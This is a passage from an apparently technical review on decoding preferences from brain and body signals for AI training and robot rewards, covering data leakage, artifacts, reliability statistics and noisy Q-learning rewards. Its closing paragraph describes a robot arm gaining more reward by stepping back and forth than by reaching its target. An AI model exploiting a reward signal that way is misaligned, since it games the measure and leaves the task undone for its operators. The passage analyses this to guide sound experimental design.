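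Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, set a harder test by having a decoder predict choices between items that were not in its training data. Participants who had not eaten for four hours looked at 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. They then made 50 choices, with each snack in only one pair. The team trained the decoder on 48 of a person's choices, had it predict the other two, and repeated this until it had predicted all 50.

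The team excluded eight of the 35 participants because they moved too much in the scanner. It left another ten out of this analysis because their choices reused the same snacks, which inflated the decoder's accuracy. For the remaining 17, the decoder was right 61.3% of the time on average. It did significantly better than chance for nine of them, averaging 68%, and averaged 53.5%, close to chance, for the other eight. The 68% is probably somewhat too high, because those nine were selected because the decoder worked for them. The decoder was equally confident about both groups, giving its predicted choice an average probability of about 73%. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants labels, because the decoder's confidence doesn't show which participants it works poorly for.

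The method used 55 minutes of viewing per person to predict 50 choices that people could make in a few minutes. Smith and colleagues wanted a method for situations where economists can't observe real choices, but they didn't test whether adding the scans improved predictions based on asking people how much they liked each snack. They also question whether Levy's participants were only looking, because they say the experiment interrupted the viewing every few trials to ask about a purchase. Levy and colleagues wrote that participants made no active choices during the viewing task. If the interruptions happened, participants may have been weighing up the items as they looked.

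The 2026 recordings made for AI training don't show whether passive viewing is enough, because both Zhang and colleagues' picture experiment and VLFEEDBACK-EEG recorded people who were deliberately making judgments.

### Wanting, liking and thinking it over

A decoder could identify a person's reaction correctly every time and still mislabel their preference. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether her business plan will work. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that she will run out of money by March. She winces at the second answer even though it's the one she wants, so a label based on the wince would mark the first as preferred.

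The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward into liking, the pleasure of having something, and wanting, the pull that makes an animal or person seek it out. He and his colleagues measured liking in rats by reactions such as licking their lips when they tasted sugar. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Raising dopamine made animals work harder for sweet food but did not make them show more pleasure in it. In addiction, people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

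The ventral striatum is a major target of this dopamine system, so a strong response there may reflect wanting more than liking. If an annotator responds this way to a chatbot answer, it could mean that she feels drawn to keep reading, even if she would rather not have started. Berridge also distinguishes this pull from wanting in the everyday sense, which involves a goal and some idea of why it is worth having. RLHF needs a signal closer to the everyday sense, one that shows which answer the person would choose after thinking about it.

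Yarkoni's argument about addiction also applies to preferences. Addiction is a matter of what happens to a person's life, so if someone had lost his job and family because of drinking, a normal brain scan couldn't show that he wasn't addicted. Similarly, if "preference" means what a person would choose on reflection, that choice is the standard, and a recording can only be evidence about it.

*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) compared brain activity with the money values that people put on environmental proposals in a survey. These values didn't correlate with brain activity, either for individuals or for the group, except that in some participants they correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control and changes of strategy.

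One interpretation is that people work out such values by deliberating, so a signal based on immediate reward misses them. Another is that the survey answers were poor measures of what people cared about. Smith and colleagues note that people answering hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to favor the option that seems more virtuous. On the second interpretation, the brain recording might reflect people's preferences more accurately than the survey. The correlations alone can't show which interpretation is right.

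A chatbot developer could test this more directly by recording an annotator's reaction to some advice, asking for a verdict by click, and asking again a week later, once the annotator has had a chance to act on the advice. If the recording and the click together predict the later verdict better than the click alone, the recording contains information about the annotator's considered preference. The developer could also train the decoder on the later verdicts and give it the topic of each question. The decoder might then learn that a wince counts against a joke but is little help in judging whether a business forecast was useful.

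## Checking that a decoder reads the brain and not something else

An accurate decoder may be relying on when an annotator gave each verdict, how her eyes moved, or how long the answers were, instead of on her brain activity. Four checks catch most of these errors. A team should first check how it split the data, because a mistake there can inflate every later result.

### Splitting the data by time, session and person

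Researchers measure a decoder's accuracy by training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Data leak when training gives the decoder information about the test answers. Overlapping windows are a simple cause. Suppose a team cuts a recording into two-second windows that start every half second, so neighboring windows share three quarters of their data. If the team then assigns windows to training and testing at random, most test windows will have a near copy in the training set, usually with the same label. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) simulated this and reports that accuracy rose as the overlap grew.

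EEG also drifts as electrode contact changes and the wearer shifts in her seat or gets tired, so avoiding overlap doesn't solve the problem. Two windows from the same few minutes resemble each other whatever she is looking at. This matters most in a block design, where the experimenter presents all the items with one label together. The decoder can then learn what the recording looked like in the third minute and output the label presented in that minute.

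The best-known dispute about block designs concerns one of the early vision studies that Donoso cites. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 categories, such as pandas and pizzas. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 from a category appeared in one 25-second block. Every block supplied both training and test data. The decoder identified the category with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

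Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reanalyzed these data and repeated the experiment. An earlier version of their paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), gives these results for the original type of decoder:

| Data and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original data, original split | 93.7% |
| Original data, after filtering out slow drift | 32.4% |
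| Original data, testing on a person left out of training | 2.7% |
| New recording, categories in random order | 0.7% |
| Same new recording, one false label for each block | 76.7% |

The last row is the most damaging. Each block in that recording mixed pictures from different categories, but the team gave every picture in a block the same false label. The decoder learned the false labels well but failed to learn the true ones, so it was identifying the block.

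The result for a left-out person is harder to interpret, because a decoder may read one brain correctly and still fail on another. Li and colleagues therefore also trained and tested on separate runs from the same person. When the order of the categories changed between runs, accuracy fell to chance.

The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020), conceding that drift had inflated the 2017 result. After filtering, their original decoder reached only 21.8% in its best frequency band, but a newer one reached 48.8%. They also tested their decoders on the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a decoder that recognized moments in time should label a blank screen with the category just before or after it. Their decoders did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, and chance was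 5%. They also objected that Li's participants had watched for over 23 minutes with no reported break, compared with about 4 minutes in the original sessions, and that Li's team hadn't reported using an eye tracker to confirm that people were looking.

These are fair reasons to doubt that Li's experiment tested EEG under the best conditions. But they don't justify the original claim, because the 48.8% comes from a split that put data from every block in both the training and test sets. When Palazzo and colleagues ran their own mixed-category experiment with false block labels, one decoder still reached 19.6%, well above chance.

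*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2021) answered some of the objections with a much larger experiment. One man looked at 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, with breaks, and the team confirmed in every run that his brain responded when a picture appeared. The best of eight decoders reached 7.0% accuracy, while the newer decoder from Palazzo's team scored 2.5%, the same as guessing. EEG therefore seems to carry some information about the category, but current decoders can extract very little of it from a single viewing. The experiment had only one participant, and several of its researchers had also worked on Li's critique.

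*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence from EEG recordings of ten watermelons. The team recorded each watermelon for over an hour and labeled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments. A simple decoder predicted the labels with 88.8% accuracy for 40 image categories, 88.7% for four emotions and 82.7% for the direction of attention. When the team kept each continuous stretch of recording entirely in training or entirely in testing, accuracy fell to chance, at 24.7% for emotion and 50.0% for attention. Filtering didn't fix the problem, because every frequency band contained enough information about when the signal was recorded to predict the labels. This weakens Palazzo's argument that fast brain rhythms are safe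 from drift.

Studies are still finding leaks of this size. *CoupleFlow* (2026), which decodes which of two voices a person is listening to, reports that testing on windows from trials used in training inflates accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that the decoder tended to confuse neighboring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, more than letters written in similar ways. That would make sense if participants had written the letters in alphabetical order and the decoder was estimating when each letter was written.

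A decoder can also score well by recognizing the person. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* tested decoders on 121 children. Older methods lost more than 24 points of accuracy when no child appeared in both training and test data, presumably because they had been recognizing each child and repeating the diagnosis. In preference work, a decoder could similarly recognize the annotator and guess from how often that person approves of pictures.

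A chatbot team should therefore mix the two models' answers throughout each session, then train the decoder on some sessions and test it on others. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers must choose electrodes and features using the training data alone. Otherwise the test data will have influenced the decoder before the test.

### Ruling out eyes, muscles and reading speed

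A decoder can pass the first check and still pick up signals that don't come from the brain. The eyeball carries an electric charge, so every eye movement changes the voltage on the scalp. Muscles in the face, jaw and neck also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's. If an annotator smiles at the answer she likes, a decoder may label the pair correctly by detecting the voltage from her cheek muscles. The label would still be useful, but a webcam could provide it for much less money by recording the smile.

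Palazzo's best result could reflect muscle activity. The newer decoder reached 48.8% using only frequencies from 55 to 95 cycles per second, compared with 19.7% using 5 to 32. Palazzo's team attributed this to attention and visual processing, which other studies link to fast rhythms. But muscle activity is also strong at these frequencies, and a viewer's muscle tension may change slowly from block to block. Using an eye tracker to confirm that someone was looking at the screen wouldn't rule this out, because it can't detect tension in muscles such as those of the jaw.

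Gaze is a subtler confound in experiments that try to decode attention. People usually look at what they attend to, and an object at the center of vision evokes a different brain response from one at the edge. A decoder may therefore appear to detect attention when it has only detected where the object was relative to the person's gaze. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* (2026) examines this problem in people watching natural videos.

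A decoder can also rely on how long someone spent reading instead of on their brain activity. Annotators spend longer on longer answers, so if they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a decoder that detects only which recording is longer will be right 60% of the time. In ZuCo, a set of EEG and eye-tracking recordings used in many EEG-to-text studies, researchers match the EEG to each word by when the reader's eyes rested on it. If a model receives one set of EEG measurements per word, the number of sets can reveal the sentence's word count, whatever the EEG values are.

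Software can remove blinks and some muscle activity from an EEG recording, but it may leave enough behind for a decoder to use. A better check is to train a second decoder on eye tracking, muscle recordings and reading times alone. If it performs as well as the EEG decoder, researchers have no evidence that the brain signal contributed anything. They can then add EEG to the second decoder's inputs, and better performance on new sessions would be some evidence that the brain signal helps.

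### Comparing with the stimulus alone and with shuffled recordings

An annotator will usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so a model given only the text of both answers can learn to predict some of her choices without any recording. Suppose such a model predicts 70% of her choices and an EEG decoder predicts 65%. The decoder's accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the EEG may reflect only features of the text that are directly available to the model. Comparing a model given the text alone with one given the text and the EEG tests whether the recording adds information.

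Even an improvement there could come from something other than her reaction, such as a clue to who she is. To test this, the team can swap each trial's recording for one from another trial by the same person in the same session, then retrain the model. The shuffled recordings still carry her identity, her usual muscle activity and much of the drift, but they no longer match what she was reading. If the model scores 72% with text and real EEG, and also 72% with text and shuffled EEG, her reactions have added nothing. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the score varies by chance.

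For continuous recordings, researchers can instead shift the whole signal in time. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* used random shifts, which preserve the rhythm of each recording but break its alignment with the events.

Random noise is a weaker control. It contains no drift, no eye movements and nothing that identifies the person, so real EEG can beat it for any of those reasons. A model trained on few examples may also memorize the noise and perform worse than a model with no extra input, so EEG could beat noise just by harming training less.

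A model that does no better with brain signals than with noise has clearly failed. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested models that were supposed to turn a reader's EEG into the sentence she was reading. They trained versions of each model on EEG and on random numbers, then tested every version on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words that match the original sentence. A model built on the language model BART scored 13.7 with EEG and 14.2 with noise. Another, built on T5, scored slightly higher with EEG, 16.6 against 15.5.

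Earlier studies had reported much higher scores because they used teacher forcing during testing, which means they gave the model the correct previous words at each step, even if its own predictions had been wrong. The language model then only had to predict the next word, which it can often do without EEG. Teacher forcing raised BART's score to 39.3 with EEG and 39.7 with noise. Without it, the EEG-trained model produced a sentence about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946 when the correct sentence was about a mediocre film.

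In a 2025 follow-up, summarized in *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo's team recommended testing models without teacher forcing and reporting how much better they perform on EEG than on noise. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the picture experiment, tested eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically distinguishable difference between performance on EEG and on noise.

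The team also collected a new dataset over eight days, in which participants read sentences and silently recalled them, with the same sentences returning several times. The models now predicted a list of numbers representing the sentence's meaning instead of writing text. Correlations between the predicted and correct lists were 9% to 17% with EEG and 1% to 7% with noise, using different sessions for training and testing.

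This is better evidence that the recordings contain useful information, but it doesn't establish that the information is linguistic. Sentences were repeated, so a model could have been tested on sentences it had trained on. A comparison with noise also can't show how much of the result came from the timing of the recall or the order of the trials, whereas a comparison with shuffled EEG could. After accounting for person and day, the team found that two recordings of the same sentence were only slightly more alike than recordings of different sentences.

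Replacing the brain data is also a good test of an AI trained on it. Spampinato's team trained an image-recognition system to reproduce codes derived from EEG, and presented the result as vision guided by the brain. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random numbers, giving each category its own pattern with some variation. On 30 categories from another image collection, their system scored 95.9% with the random codes and 94.9% without any codes. Apparently, any codes that distinguished the categories would have worked.

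### Asking what the label describes

The remaining check is whether the label records a person's judgment or a property of the stimulus that the experimenter already knew. Spampinato's labels were the categories of the photographs, so even a perfect decoder would have told the team only which category it had shown. Robot studies often have a similar problem when they label a move as a mistake because the program planned it as one, whether or not the person watching noticed.

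A decoder may also detect a property other than the one the labels describe. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) examined a dataset in which 14 people imagined saying words or single speech sounds. Decoders could tell the two types of prompt apart with a score of 0.84, so they could succeed at any comparison in which one class contained more words than the other, without decoding speech. When the researchers used only the single sounds, one result fell from 2.9 points above chance to 0.2 points below it.

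When the same stimuli appear in both training and test data, a decoder can learn to identify even meaningless labels. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, studied a dataset in which ten people saw the same 72 pictures 72 times each. Of 19 papers that used it, 18 appeared to test decoders on pictures also used in training, which inflated accuracy by an estimated 4.5% to 7.4%. Kilgallen's team also sorted the pictures into made-up categories whose members had nothing in common. The decoders could still identify these categories because they had learned responses to individual pictures.

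For preference labels, the most informative test items are those that divide people. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, a decoder can predict 80% of their preferences correctly by detecting only what makes A popular, without using any information about the individual. This doesn't work when annotators split evenly on a pair. A decoder that can distinguish the people who preferred A from those who preferred B, on pairs absent from its training data, must be using information about the person. The earlier checks can then help establish whether that information comes from the person's brain.

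### A checklist for any study

1. Did the experimenters mix the labels throughout the recording, or did each label have its own block?
2. Do the training and test data come from different sessions and different items? If the decoder is meant for new people, did the team test it on new people?
3. Did the team choose electrodes, frequencies and settings without looking at the test data?
4. How accurate is a decoder that uses only eye movements, muscle activity and reading time?
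5. How accurate is a model that sees only the stimulus, and does adding the recording improve it?
6. Do real recordings beat shuffled ones from the same person and session, after retraining?
7. During testing, does the model receive only information that it would have in actual use?
8. Does the result beat always giving the most common label, with enough test trials to rule out luck?
9. Does the label record this person's judgement, and does the decoder still work on items about which people disagree?

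## Measuring how stable the signal is over time and across people

A decoder can pass all of these checks and still produce different results a week later, or fail on another annotator. Before paying for thousands of labels, a team needs to know how much the signal changes while the person's preferences stay the same.

### Reliability as a number

Test-retest reliability is how far a measure ranks the same people or items the same way when researchers take it again. They usually report it as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

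$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between people and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance from unsystematic changes between recordings. Suppose five annotators respond to an answer with strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on Monday, and 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5 a week later. Four stay in the same order, but the one who had the weakest response now has the second strongest. The variance between people is 1 and the error variance is 1.5, so the ICC is 1/2.5, or 0.4. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

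This version of the ICC doesn't change when everyone's response shifts by the same amount. If all five responses had been two points weaker in the second week, the ICC would still be 0.4, but a decoder that marks an answer as "liked" when the response is above a fixed level would have produced quite different labels.

A low ICC can also mean that what is being measured changed between sessions. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) points out that test-retest reliability assumes the true score stays the same. If an annotator changes her mind about an answer between sessions, the ICC falls even if the decoder was right both times. For states that fluctuate, researchers can compare two halves of one recording instead.

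### The dispute over fMRI

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 1,146 ICCs from 56 articles on fMRI tasks. The average ICC was 0.397 when researchers reported every value they had calculated and 0.705 when they reported only values above some cutoff, which shows how much selective reporting can inflate apparent reliability. Regions in the cortex were more reliable than deeper ones, which is a bad sign for proposals like Donoso's that rely on the ventral striatum.

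The team then analyzed two newer datasets from modern scanners. In the Human Connectome Project, 45 people did seven tasks twice, about 140 days apart, and the average ICC for the brain region each task was meant to activate was 0.251. In the Dunedin Study, 20 people did four tasks twice, about 79 days apart, and the average was 0.309. Measurements of the cortex's average thickness in the same people had ICCs of about 0.95, so the scanners didn't cause the low values.

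Better analysis doesn't seem to fix low reliability at single locations in the brain. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, tried 240 ways of analyzing a task in which people anticipate winning money. They used three samples of 60 to 119 people and mostly compared two runs from the same visit. The best median ICC ranged from 0.43 to 0.55 across the samples. Comparing the anticipation of a win with rest, rather than with a neutral cue, raised reliability but made the result harder to interpret.

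Yet all 11 tasks that Elliott's team analyzed strongly activated their target regions in the group as a whole. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains how an effect can be dependable in a group and still rank individuals poorly. Students did well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, people report which way an arrow points, and they respond more slowly when the arrows around it point the other way. The ICC for this slowdown was 0.40 in one group of students, although the response times used to calculate it had ICCs of 0.66 and 0.74. Subtracting one response time from the other removes much of the variation between people, such as differences in general speed, so noise makes up a larger share of what remains.

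A group effect is easier to detect when everyone responds alike, but ranking individuals requires them to differ. If the five annotators' error variance stayed at 1.5 while the variance between them rose from 1 to 6, the ICC would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 without any improvement in the equipment.

Kragel and colleagues replied in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* (2021) that Elliott's team had relied on small samples and outdated measures of single regions. They cited eight pain studies and a study of emotional images with over 300 people, in which models trained on patterns across the brain had short-term ICCs above 0.75. They also argued that some uses only require detecting when a mental state is present, not ranking people. By that standard, they found excellent reliability over about four months in the same Human Connectome Project data.

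In *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) applied a fixed pattern of brain activity, developed on other people, to 295 participants who received painful heat. Its test-retest reliability (ICC) within a day was 0.84, with about 70 trials per person. In two further studies, it was 0.74 over five days with 30 trials and 0.46 over a month with five trials. The studies with longer intervals also used fewer trials, so we can't tell from these figures how much reliability was lost to time alone.

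The pattern was also much better at tracking one person's pain from trial to trial (standardized effect size 1.45) than at showing which people felt more pain (0.49). This favors preference labeling, where a decoder has to rank two answers for one annotator without comparing annotators. Elliott's low ICCs therefore don't rule out useful labels. But painful heat is a much stronger stimulus than a slightly better answer, so the pain result doesn't show that a preference pattern would be equally stable.

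Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, scanned 27 people in six sessions as they did a color-naming task, with over 200 trials per session. Using a statistical model that separates noise between trials from lasting differences between people, they found near-maximal reliability over several months in many frontal and parietal regions. That result applies to the stable response after the noise is separated out, so a developer who labels a pair of answers from one reading still has to deal with the noise.

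### EEG, fNIRS and pupils

Averaged EEG responses are often more stable than fMRI signals from a single brain region. *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.917 for the P300 to images that participants were looking for. The late positive potential, a slower response linked to emotional importance, was less stable, with ICCs of 0.558 for erotic pictures and 0.790 for neutral ones. In *Disaggregation of between- and within-subject effects of internalizing symptoms on P300 amplitude* (2026), adolescents' P300 amplitudes correlated at 0.73 over two months and 0.69 over two years.

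These figures describe people's average responses over many trials, but a preference label may depend on a single trial. They also come mostly from controlled settings. *Gaboxadol increases resting theta and alpha power without affecting evoked responses* (2026) measured responses to sounds in people with fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition. The ICC was 0.85 between two laboratory recordings and 0.64 between two home recordings, though the confidence interval for the home recordings ran from 0.05 to 0.90.

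A team using fNIRS or pupil size would have to measure reliability in its own labeling task, because an ICC from one task is weak evidence of reliability in another. An fNIRS headband may sit slightly differently each day, and pupils vary with lighting and tiredness. Participants in the robot and video-game study by Santaniello and colleagues did three or four tasks lasting 2 to 5 minutes each, too short a period to show whether the signal would be the same a week later.

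### How noise hides a relationship

Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Suppose a brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and people's stated preferences have a reliability of 0.8. Even if both reflect the same thing, their expected correlation is only $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.57. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.28. A weak correlation with clicks is therefore poor evidence that the brain contains no information about preferences, though it may still mean this recording is of little use.

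Small studies easily miss relationships that noise has weakened, and the median fMRI study had fewer than 30 participants. Elliott and colleagues calculate that with an ICC of 0.397, researchers would need more than 214 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, even if the other measure were perfectly reliable.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of impulse control, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. But Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) warn in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* that such corrections are unstable. They estimate that noise between trials in 24 existing tasks was about eight times as large as the true variation between people. The correction also doesn't help a chatbot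 developer, who has to train on the noisy labels.

### What repeated readings can fix

The developer can reduce noise by taking more readings. If each reading is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of nine is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.67^{k}\, 0.33^{9-k} \approx 0.86$$

The sum includes every case in which at least five of the nine readings are right. A majority vote of three readings would be right about 75% of the time. Nine readings take over four minutes at 28 seconds each, the time per reading in Zhang and colleagues' picture experiment. The annotator could have clicked many times in that time.

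For a continuous measure, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ readings:

$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1 + (n-1)R_1}$$

where $R_1$ is the reliability of one reading. If each pain score in Han's same-day test averaged about 70 trials, an ICC of 0.84 implies a reliability of only about 0.07 for a single trial. Han and colleagues themselves conclude that excellent reliability takes at least 60 trials.

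Both formulas assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the worse answer contains a good joke, and the decoder mistakes amusement for preference every time. If the decoder is right 84% of the time on the other pairs, its overall accuracy is still 67%. But nine votes raise accuracy to only 79%, and more votes can't raise it past 80%. Using nine people instead of one wouldn't help if they all laughed at the joke, and it would measure the group's preference instead of the individual's.

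Readings taken close together also share errors. Santaniello and colleagues, for example, started a new window every 1 to 2 seconds, so their windows overlapped. Nine consecutive six-second windows, each starting 1.5 seconds after the last, cover only 18 seconds, as much data as three windows that don't overlap. If the annotator moved her head during those seconds, several votes could be wrong for the same reason.

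Repeating the same answer causes a different problem, because people habituate to it. A surprising sentence is less surprising the second time, and by the third reading the annotator may be skimming. If the decoder's accuracy falls from 67% on the first reading to 55% on the second and 50% on the third, a majority vote of the three is right only 61% of the time, which is worse than using the first reading alone. Weighting each vote by its reading's accuracy avoids this loss, but here the result would always match the first reading.

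*Examining sources of variability in repeated testing of the reward positivity* (Boere, Hammerstrom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the P300 and an EEG response to rewards changed systematically in size when 26 adults repeated the same two tasks five times over about two hours. A labeling team could copy this design to look for such changes.

### Moving a decoder to a new person

Cross-subject transfer means using a decoder on someone whose data it wasn't trained on. This is difficult partly because the cortex folds differently in each person, so similar activity can point in different directions and produce different voltages at the same electrode. People also use different strategies for the same task. One annotator may read both answers closely before deciding, while another checks the conclusions and skims the rest, so their brains may be doing different things at the same moment.

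Some people can't use certain brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). When a system relies on imagined movement, for example, some users never produce EEG changes clear enough for it to detect. Researchers have called this "BCI illiteracy", though the problem may lie with the decoder and not the user. Preference decoding may have a similar problem, since the decoder in Smith and colleagues' snack experiment worked for only about half of the participants.

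When a decoder works poorly on a new person, the usual remedy is calibration. The person provides some labeled recordings, and the team adjusts the decoder to fit them. In Santaniello and colleagues' fNIRS study, decoders fell to about chance on new people, and calibration recovered only part of the lost performance. A hundred 28-second trials, each requiring a click, take about 47 minutes, so calibration is hard to justify unless it lasts beyond that session.

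Functional alignment tries to reduce the need for labels. Two people watch the same film while researchers record their brains, and each recording becomes a table with one row for each moment and one column for each measured location. Researchers then look for the rotation $Q$ that brings the new person's table, $X_{\text{new}}$, as close as possible to the reference person's, $X_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \; \lVert X_{\text{new}}\,Q - X_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

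The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ means $Q$ can rotate or reflect the new person's pattern but not stretch it. Researchers apply the same $Q$ to her later recordings and give the result to a decoder trained on the reference person. The film is used to match the two people's recordings, so nobody has to click. But a $Q$ that works for film scenes may not work for judgments about text. It would also be a mistake to fit $Q$ on answers that the two people judge differently, because the fit would make their reactions as similar as possible, and the developer wants to measure their disagreement.

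Another approach is to pretrain a large model on unlabeled EEG from many people. Developers hide parts of each recording, train the model to fill in the gaps, and then fine-tune it on a small labeled dataset for a specific task. A model trained on many people and headsets might need less calibration for a new person or headset. However, filling in gaps also teaches it to predict blinks, muscle activity and features that identify the wearer, so it needs the same checks as any other decoder. To show that it can decode preferences in new people, a team would have to test it on people left out of both pretraining and fine-tuning, using pairs of answers on which those people disagree.

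### Whose preferences the model learns

If decoders work for only some people, the AI may learn mostly from those people. Suppose half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and the decoder is right 80% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second. Then 65% of the labels will favor short answers, even though opinion is evenly divided. The labels from people who prefer long answers are random, so on average they push the model in neither direction.

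Excluding people whose signals are hard to decode makes this worse. In the example, 80% of the remaining labels would favor short answers. Overall label accuracy would rise from 65% to 80%, so the team might think it had improved the dataset. The decoder's confidence didn't reveal the problem in the snack experiment, and it may not here either.

This distorts the result only if people who are hard to decode have different preferences from the rest, which could easily be true. Hair and skin color can affect fNIRS recordings, and a tightly fitting EEG cap is harder to use with some hairstyles. Age, medication and disability can also change a recording, and may affect what people need from a chatbot. Santaniello and colleagues' participants were all between 19 and 27, so their study can't show how well its decoders would work for older people.

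A team can check whether excluding people whose signals it can't decode would bias the labels by asking everyone, including those people, to click on the same sample of pairs. If the two groups' clicks differ, labels decoded from one group can't represent the other. The team could then keep using clicks from the people whose signals it can't decode, and weight the labels so that each group has the influence it would have had if everyone had clicked.

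## Using brain and body responses as reward for agents and robots

Researchers have mostly tried using brain signals as rewards for cursors, simulated agents and robot arms. They usually know the right move in these tasks, so they can count the decoder's errors and see how those errors affect the agent's behavior. This is much harder to do with chatbot answers.

### One turn of the loop

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), people watched a robot arm search for a target. They knew where the target was, but the arm's controller didn't. If the arm moved left when the target was on the right, the watcher noticed the mistake and her brain produced an error-related potential. A decoder classified the EEG from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the movement began as showing an error or not. The controller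 received a reward of −1 if the decoder detected an error and +1 otherwise, then adjusted its estimates and made the next move.

The controller used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. Here the state is the arm's position, and the number estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. After each move, the algorithm makes the update

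$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received and $s'$ is the new position. The discount $\gamma$, which the team set to 0.4, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$, set to 0.1, limits how far a single reading can move the estimate. The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is called the value target, because each update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward it.

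Developers can use a decoder's output as the reward $r$, either alone or added to a reward from the task. They can also adjust the value target directly with it. Many newer systems store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. In these systems, the output can set the replay priority, which is how often a stored move is reused, without changing the move's reward.

### What decoder errors do to the reward

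Suppose the decoder is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the agent does. A right move then earns +1 with probability $1-e$ and −1 with probability $e$, so its average reward is

$$(1-e)(+1) + e(-1) = 1 - 2e$$

A wrong move earns $-(1-2e)$ on average, where $e$ is the decoder's error rate. Errors therefore multiply the average reward by $1-2e$, which doesn't change which move is better as long as $e$ is below 0.5. If the decoder is right 74% of the time, as it was in Iturrate's experiments, the average rewards are +0.48 and −0.48. An agent that tries both moves often enough will still find the right one, but more slowly. It takes about 14 readings for a right move's average reward to be two standard errors above zero when $e = 0.26$, and three when $e = 0.1$. At $e = 0.5$ the rewards are pure noise, and above that the agent learns to do the opposite of what the watcher wants.

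The shrinkage matters more if the robot also has a reward from the task. Halving the brain reward doubles the relative weight of a collision penalty, for example, unless the developers correct for it.

Decoders also tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Suppose a move gets −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 when it doesn't. If the decoder raises false alarms on a share $f$ of right moves and misses a share $m$ of wrong ones, the average reward is $1-2f$ for a right move and $2m-1$ for a wrong one. With 10% false alarms and 40% misses, these averages are +0.8 and −0.2. The right move still gets more reward, but an arm that steps away from its target and back again gets an average total of 0.6, where a perfect decoder would give it 0. If the task ends when the arm reaches the target, the arm may get more reward by repeating these two moves than by finishing.

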